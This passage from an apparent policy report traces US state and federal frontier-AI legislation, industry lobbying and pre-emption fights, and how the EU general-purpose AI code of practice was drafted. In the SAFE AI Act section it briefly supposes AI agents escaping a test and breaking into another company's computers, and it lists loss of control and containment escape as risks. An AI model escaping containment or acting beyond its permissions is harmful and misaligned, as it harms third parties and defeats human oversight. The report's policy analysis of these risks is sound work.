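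OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it followed the European code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law, SB 53, went less far, letting the Office of Emergency Services accept incident reports that companies file under equivalent federal rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

### New York moves towards California's text

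New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California legislators were still amending SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores, who had worked in the technology industry, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, their bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

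New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the bill, and technology companies lobbied her in the meantime. She proposed replacing most of it with California's wording. The compromise removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Bores and Gounardes kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and secured the creation of a new office to oversee developers.

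Copying SB 53 let Hochul answer the complaint that every state was writing different rules. It also brought into New York law the concessions Wiener had made to get Newsom's signature in California.

### Pre-emption as a strategy

Companies that dislike state laws can fight them one at a time or ask Congress to pre-empt them all, which means overriding them with federal law. Congress could impose a moratorium, which stops states from regulating without replacing their laws. It could also replace state laws with a federal ceiling, a national standard that no state may exceed, or set a federal floor, which lets states go further. Most technology companies want a ceiling or a moratorium, and most safety campaigners will accept only a floor.

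The usual argument for pre-emption is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about adoption. Only a handful of the 131 laws regulate how companies develop frontier models, which weakens the figure as an argument against SB 53 or RAISE. Butler (2025) wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there was no evidence AI companies could not comply with existing laws. He runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center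 (EPIC), which campaigns for state privacy laws.

The first serious attempt to stop states from regulating AI was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. Senate rules bar provisions that do not affect the budget from such bills, so the Commerce Committee, led by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. A state that wanted the money would have to stop regulating AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the provision, as Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had proposed. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

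President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that technology companies welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it.

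A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can make it harder to pass or defend one. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill, HB 286. The bill largely copied SB 53 and added plans to protect children from chatbots. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* reported that people thought David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, was behind the intervention, and that AI companies did not seem particularly worried about the bill. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

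Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled. The administration did not have to win in court in either state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's criticism that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The 2024 law also had critics within Colorado, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

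The same strategy failed in Illinois. Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network opposed SB 315, the audit bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported, but the state House passed it unanimously in May 2026. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that opponents of regulation had hurt themselves by blocking a federal law, because each new state law increased what they would have to concede in a later deal. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". A year earlier, companies might have obtained pre-emption in return for publishing safety plans, but after Illinois they would probably have to accept audits as well.

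### Campaign money

Both sides also spent money on elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. It supports a single national framework and opposes candidates who favour strict state laws. Its first announced target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Such a campaign can influence other legislators even if the target wins, because they see that writing a similar bill may lead to heavy spending against them.

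Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own political committees, which concentrate on state elections. It set up two of these committees in early 2026, while states were considering dozens of AI bills. State elections are cheaper than federal ones, so the same money goes further there.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so the public knows less about its other funders. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in July, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Anthropic's gift was about a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025, but it was large enough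 to make Anthropic the best-known funder of the campaign for AI regulation.

The November 2026 elections are poor evidence of what any of this money achieved. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That national swing would have carried many candidates regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Groups that back candidates in both parties can also choose likely winners and then count those victories as their own successes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than frontier models.

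One earlier contest shows that a state legislator can win despite White House opposition to his AI bill. Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286, beat a sitting state senator 69.5% to 30.5% in the June Republican primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Leading the Future was better at raising money than at getting a federal ceiling on state laws. By December, the main frontier bills in Congress all let stronger state laws stand. The summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, probably contributed more to this than Public First's money, because they gave legislators in both parties a reason to act.

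### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the effort to codify CAISI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, whereas auditors in Illinois check only whether a developer follows its own plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* interprets the draft as giving auditors no power to force a developer to change anything.

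Safety advocates disagreed about the trade. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought it worth making, because the law would start building federal oversight and waiting for a better Congress would take time. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework so far but thought its pre-emption clause made it harmful overall. He could have supported the bill with a narrower clause, while people who see states as the main source of progress would have objected to any such clause. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court.

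*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft's supporters included the Business Software Alliance, which had opposed even voluntary verification in California. The audits would apply to a few very large developers, while all of the alliance's members might benefit from fewer state rules. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised the draft's pre-emption of state rules. Leading House Democrats said the draft could not serve as the basis for "productive dialogue". They also did not want to give Republicans a victory before the November elections.

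Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explained. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size:

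- Any developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, must also let a licensed private verifier (IVO) assess whether its precautions are good enough.

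If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who may suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90. The secretary can renew an order only after a new finding, and has to justify it at a hearing if the developer asks for one. No other federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised measures like the export control order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in the summer, unless officials found another reason for them.

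The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less strict than its procedure suggests. It defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might cure several diseases could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of causing a disaster, and the people at risk might not be those who benefit. The official in charge may raise the size thresholds but not lower them. If researchers found a way to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

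The bill deals more carefully with lenient verifiers. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put unwelcome findings in writing. Fathom (2026), which had promoted IVOs in California, praised the competition among verifiers but wanted the government to be able to demand improvements before a catastrophe was imminent.

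The July version also permanently barred states from adding new duties for developers on catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Carson also leads, pointed out that state laws would lose their force at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. ARI also objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model.

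In September, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for more: standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations and a federal floor (ARI, 2026). Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models, but would also override state laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push such a bill through before the new Congress met.

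### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

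In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft with FRONTIER and found it weaker in several respects. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

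Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm to the public if it did not suspend the model. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Requiring officials to go to court protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but this draft also set a high threshold and gave the court a one-sided list of harms to consider.

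Hashim did find parts of it better than FRONTIER, including its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### The bills after the election

Trahan published a revised summary of FRONTIER on 19 November. The revision made the bill's protections a minimum for state laws instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. On the same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September he had welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them at every developer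 (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The table relies on Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for the three bills that followed the election.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | When the government may block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed IVOs | When the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden |
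| Anthropic's draft, October | Self-certified evaluators | When a federal court finds an imminent risk | Overridden |
| FRONTIER, revised in November | IVOs | When a model is dangerous | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | When the commerce secretary finds a model unacceptably dangerous | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Before every release, since each advanced model needs approval | Survive |

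MONITOR requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, while the other proposals allow the release unless somebody intervenes. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases under MONITOR, but under the other proposals the models would come out anyway. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The proposals also differ on who pays when a model causes harm. In July, FRONTIER relied on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order, but gave victims no new right to compensation. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, the developer could not defend itself by saying it never told them to. SB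 1047 had tried to make developers responsible for serious harm, but the state bills that followed mostly avoided the subject.

The SAFE AI Act draft is also the only one of the bills that directly addresses the speed of AI progress. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the developer's research, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But apart from the commerce secretary's emergency powers, most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

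Under a federal floor, judges would have to decide whether each state law was "more protective" than FRONTIER. This would be difficult if, for example, one state required annual audits and another required approval before release. Companies would also still face most of the varied state rules they have complained about. They may still prefer a floor to having no federal law, because a strict enough floor would give states less reason to add their own rules.

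Trump could veto any of these bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that in September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". California is returning to ideas from the bill Newsom vetoed. On 18 November he released recommendations for safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the theory behind IVOs, and Rob Reich, formerly of the US AI Safety Institute, among the experts who advised on them.

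### Conviction or competitive advantage?

When an AI company asks for regulation, its leaders may believe the danger is real, or they may want rules that hurt competitors more than themselves. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, suspects both motives. He told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of these views were "very genuinely held", but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Mozilla estimated in September that the best models with freely downloadable weights were only about four months behind the leading closed ones. If a law required companies to be able to shut down their models, those running them on their own servers could easily comply, but those that had let thousands of people download them would find it nearly impossible.

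Company leaders' speeches and essays are consistent with both conviction and the pursuit of advantage, so the wording a company requests in a bill is better evidence of motive. If its leaders are acting on conviction, some of the rules they request should place new burdens on the company. If they are seeking an advantage, the rules should burden others much more than the company itself.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the Illinois law doesn't clearly pass either test. Both laws mostly required what the company already did, so it gave up little by supporting them. But their main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and rivals of that size can afford to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. The laws put some pressure on careless large developers without keeping new companies out.

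OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 went further, calling for federal assessments of frontier models, a new market of private assessors, and liability for severe harms with no blanket immunity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that the assessments would have force only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every release. It also noted that the blueprint gave only a single principle to liability, which would give the other duties consequences. The blueprint was therefore vaguest about potentially its most expensive promise. Brockman's funding of Leading the Future is another reason for doubt, although the money was his own, not the company's.

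Neither explanation accounts well for Anthropic's October draft. A company trying to burden its rivals would have wanted strict licensing of evaluators, and one acting only on its fears about AI would have made it easier to stop a dangerous model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. This fits the text better, and Anthropic had grounds for the fear after the government had taken its models offline. But FRONTIER already limited emergency orders and gave developers a hearing and an appeal in court, so the draft went further than it needed to protect developers from arbitrary officials.

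On 30 November Amodei proposed much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses an advanced model, government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside every developer. Amodei also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Kaplan also favours the wait. It would especially burden Anthropic, so proposing it is better evidence of conviction than anything the company had asked for in October. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied that slowing development was not enough.

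The timing of Amodei's proposal allows a less generous interpretation, since he wrote it six weeks after the leak embarrassed his company and four weeks after voters elected a Congress more likely to regulate it. He called the proposal "an early outline", and a bill would still have to specify which models the wait covers and who may waive it.

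## How the European Union's code of practice was written

The European Union already had a law covering frontier developers while Congress was still debating how to regulate them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could arise from the models' advanced abilities. The Act barely explains how to do this. Thirteen outside experts worked out the details in a voluntary code of practice between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025, and published their drafts as they went. Some lobbying papers are also public, so readers can compare what companies and campaigners wanted with what they got.

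### Why the Act left the details to a code

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year, and legislators hurried to add some. National governments wanted to extend the rules for high-risk products to these models, while the European Parliament wanted to write specific duties into the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to "un-tested norms" and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final Act adopted a version of their idea, with general duties in the law and an explanation of how developers can meet them in a code of practice.

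*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, treats the use of a voluntary code as a success for technology lobbyists. It says that negotiators severely weakened the binding duties during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and moved important safeguards into the code. But legislators also had a practical reason to keep the details out of the law, because AI was changing faster than they could amend a statute. The EU usually fills such gaps with technical standards, which take years to write. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the code was meant to fill the gap until standards existed.

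A developer may ignore the code, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way to comply with the Act. Signatories can expect fewer requests for information, and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. If the experts had failed to produce an adequate code, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules. The companies had bargaining power too, because a code that no large developer signed would have been nearly useless. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

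### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Office, a unit the Commission had created in January 2024, organised the drafting. It opened a consultation just before the Act entered into force and received 427 submissions. It chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who were unpaid and had to be free of financial interests. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on assessing, reducing and governing systemic risk.

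Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about advanced AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for transparency, also co-wrote the expert report that preceded California's SB 53. Most of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and Montreal. The safety groups consisted mainly of specialists in AI and its governance, and only the chairs responsible for copyright were lawyers.

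Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs then wrote a draft, collected written comments, held meetings and rewrote it. The first draft, published on 14 November, had 36 pages, and the second, published five weeks later, had 66. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that the first drew 354 submissions and that the chairs had not had time to address all of them. A third draft followed on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline.

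Nobody voted on the text, and the chairs did not need a consensus. They could keep a rule that most participants disliked, as long as the AI Office would endorse the code and enough developers would sign it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed that the third draft drew largely on the developers' own safety practices and their earlier international promises.

### The complaint about privileged access

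The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations as participants, but it invited only model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the invited companies, almost half, were American, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The other 350 or so organisations mostly took part in large online meetings, where they could respond only with emojis. They had to submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and there they heard that the chairs could make only minor changes.

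Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they could explain their objections and answer questions in small meetings with the chairs, which rights groups usually could not do in the plenaries.

The AI Act gives some support to the AI Office's decision to hold separate workshops for developers. It provides for developers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may "support the process". Developers also know the most about their models, and only they can sign the code. Other participants could ask the chairs for private meetings, though this was harder for groups with only one person following the whole process. These are good reasons to hold separate workshops, but they don't justify withholding the minutes, which other participants could have used to answer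 the companies' arguments.

Near the end of the drafting, on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. If so, those companies could bargain over exact wording that nobody else had seen.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 for work that included promoting Microsoft's AI assistant to French companies. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which Anthropic later chose as an embedded evaluator. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports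 that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

The consultants did not write the code, but insiders said they prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. When there are hundreds of submissions, a summary can determine which arguments the chairs notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem.

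The Commission had not answered the investigators' questions when they published. Its public statements stressed how many people had taken part, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits "13 independent experts, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders". The chairs had written in the second draft that they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some participants agreed that it was inclusive but said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. None of these statements addresses the charge that developers had better access than everyone else.

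### How two provisions changed

Better access does not show that the companies got what they wanted. The table follows two provisions that they disliked.

| Version | Evaluation by outsiders | List of systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A measure on assessments by independent experts | Six risks, including large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Evaluators to get "non-restrictive" access to models | Discrimination still on the main list; a new optional list for other risks |
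| Third draft, March 2025 | Required before and after release, with exemptions | Discrimination moved to the optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required, with two exceptions; evaluators to get "adequate" access | Four risks |

The second draft required developers to give outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power. Microsoft argued in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* that this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies gave access to a few chosen assessors on strict conditions. Microsoft sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register. Lobbying national governments made sense because they sit on the AI Board, which had to help assess the finished code. Google made a similar case to the German finance ministry a week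 later. Its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* said that mandatory outside assessments contradicted the Act, could expose company secrets and would create bottlenecks.

Observers disagreed about whether the third draft weakened the requirement for outside evaluation. LexisNexis (2025), a legal publisher, described it as narrower. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the chairs had "considerably diluted" the code as a whole, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside evaluation. The think tank interface (2025) argued that strict outside assessments before release were vital to protect citizens and the integrity of companies' safety processes. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for compulsory testing by qualified third parties.

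Microsoft tried again in April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It pointed to a passage in the Act's preamble that lets developers test models internally or externally, and noted that qualified evaluators were scarce. It wanted the code merely to encourage an outside assessment before release, and only when three conditions were met:

- the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones
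- the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks itself
- the developer could find qualified assessors

The final text kept the requirement for outside evaluators, with two exceptions that the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. A developer can do without them if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

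The two exceptions resemble Microsoft's first and third conditions. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's comment shows that earlier drafts already contained exemptions, so Microsoft may have been adapting the chairs' wording rather than supplying it. Microsoft did not get its main demand, that outside assessment be optional. The change from "non-restrictive" to "adequate" access suited the companies better, and the code does not settle what "adequate" means in practice. The second exception could also prove generous while few organisations can do outside assessments.

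The idea of outside evaluation was in the first draft, and several of the chairs were AI safety specialists who may have wanted it from the beginning. The people who campaigned for it therefore cannot take credit for the result either.

### Why discrimination left the main list

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the first draft listed six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated the risks that every signatory had to assess from optional ones. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved to the optional group.

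The third draft changed the code so that a developer had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's preamble lists discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. It blamed the change on a narrow reading of the law, in which a risk counts as systemic only if a model's most advanced abilities cause it. Discrimination fits this reading badly because a model doesn't have to be advanced to be biased. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated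 the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission expressing "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the Act.

The timing and identical wording suggest that Google and Microsoft coordinated their requests and that somebody acted on them. But officials already had their own doubts. Before the companies commented on the second draft, the AI Office had added a note to it, pointing out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggesting that the Office's own guidelines might be a better place for the subject. The chairs may have accepted the companies' argument, followed the officials, or reached the same legal view themselves. They cannot easily say which, because they signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

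Other changes to the list match the companies' requests less closely. In its April paper, also sent to Germany's economics ministry, Microsoft wanted harmful manipulation to become optional too, arguing that it depends more on the finished product than on the underlying model. The final code kept it as one of four specified risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Automated AI research, later one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting a slowdown, was no longer listed separately, though neither Microsoft's two papers nor Google's summary included that request.

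The clearest textual match concerns copyright. In its February paper, Google asked that checks on training data be subject to "reasonable efforts". In the third draft, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a duty to carry out copyright checks on other people's datasets became a promise to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Lawyers often use that phrase, but Google probably influenced the draft, since the same words appeared on the same subject a few weeks later. A source who followed the negotiations said that companies resisted the copyright rules far more than outside evaluation. Leading developers already gave some evaluators access voluntarily, whereas strict copyright rules could have restricted the data they needed for training.

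### Did the code exceed the law?

Microsoft, Google and Meta complained that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. The US mission to the EU also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission, according to Euronews (2025). The chairs said the Act's provisions had "principally guided" them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden".

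The Act does not require outside evaluation, so Microsoft had a reasonable legal point. But a voluntary code can go beyond the legal minimum, because a developer that dislikes it may comply with the Act in another way. The companies' best reply is that developers that refuse to sign face closer scrutiny and less certainty about what the AI Office will accept.

Some of the complaints evidently succeeded. The chairs dropped the key performance indicators, detailed measures of compliance that Google had said would distract staff from real safety work. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) found the final code simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, though still too bureaucratic. Benifei and other leading members of the Parliament accepted it as a compromise that kept the core protections despite "intense lobbying".

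### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that developers could use the code to show compliance. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. Google said that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began", but that the rules could still slow the development of AI there (quoted in Brussels Signal, *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

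Meta refused to sign the code, calling the EU's approach "overreach" and saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Iyer, 2025, *Google says it will sign EU’s AI code of practice*). The developer xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. The AI Act still applies to non-signatories that offer their models in Europe, but Meta's refusal deprived the Commission of a convenient way to check the company's compliance.

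### Enforcement and the next code

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office can enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. It gives them regular contact with the officials who will decide what phrases such as "adequate access" require.

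The AI Office is using much the same drafting method for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, and companies are making similar complaints. A company that expects several drafts has good reason to object strongly to the first. In a 2026 response, Google said that the first draft of the labelling code introduced requirements with "no basis" in the Act, and that the second draft was better but still had deficiencies.

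### Standards written by committee

For high-risk systems such as hiring tools, the Act relies on technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard complies with the rules the standard covers, whereas a company that signs the code can only offer it as evidence of compliance.

Standards writers also work differently from the code's chairs. Experts meet in working groups, where a convenor prepares drafts and tries to reach a consensus. Many of them work for companies that can pay for years of meetings. *Intellectual property for all*, from urheber.info, quotes a critique that describes independent experts and civil society as "out-numbered, under-funded" and says that corporations are writing the rules for their own products. Company employees help write the standards themselves, whereas AI developers had privileged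 access to the people who wrote the code. Seeking consensus also lets a well-staffed minority delay a text, while the code's chairs could overrule objections and finish within a year.

The standards for high-risk systems have run late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, with their start depending partly on whether standards were ready. This would give companies more time to prepare, but the people those rules protect would have to wait. Tying the rules to the standards would also give committee members whose employers dislike the rules less reason to finish quickly, even if nobody delays the work deliberately. No comparable standard exists for general-purpose models. The Commission had not requested one when the code took effect, so the code may last for years even though it was intended as a stopgap.

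The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission presented as simplification. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) calls the package deregulation that will mainly benefit business. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares it with the positions of large technology companies and their associations, and attributes much of it to their lobbying. As with the code's drafts and the companies' papers, similarity alone doesn't show that lobbying caused the changes. European leaders had been promising to make the economy more competitive, so the Commission had its own reasons to propose what the companies wanted.

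## Whether money, staff and information amount to regulatory capture

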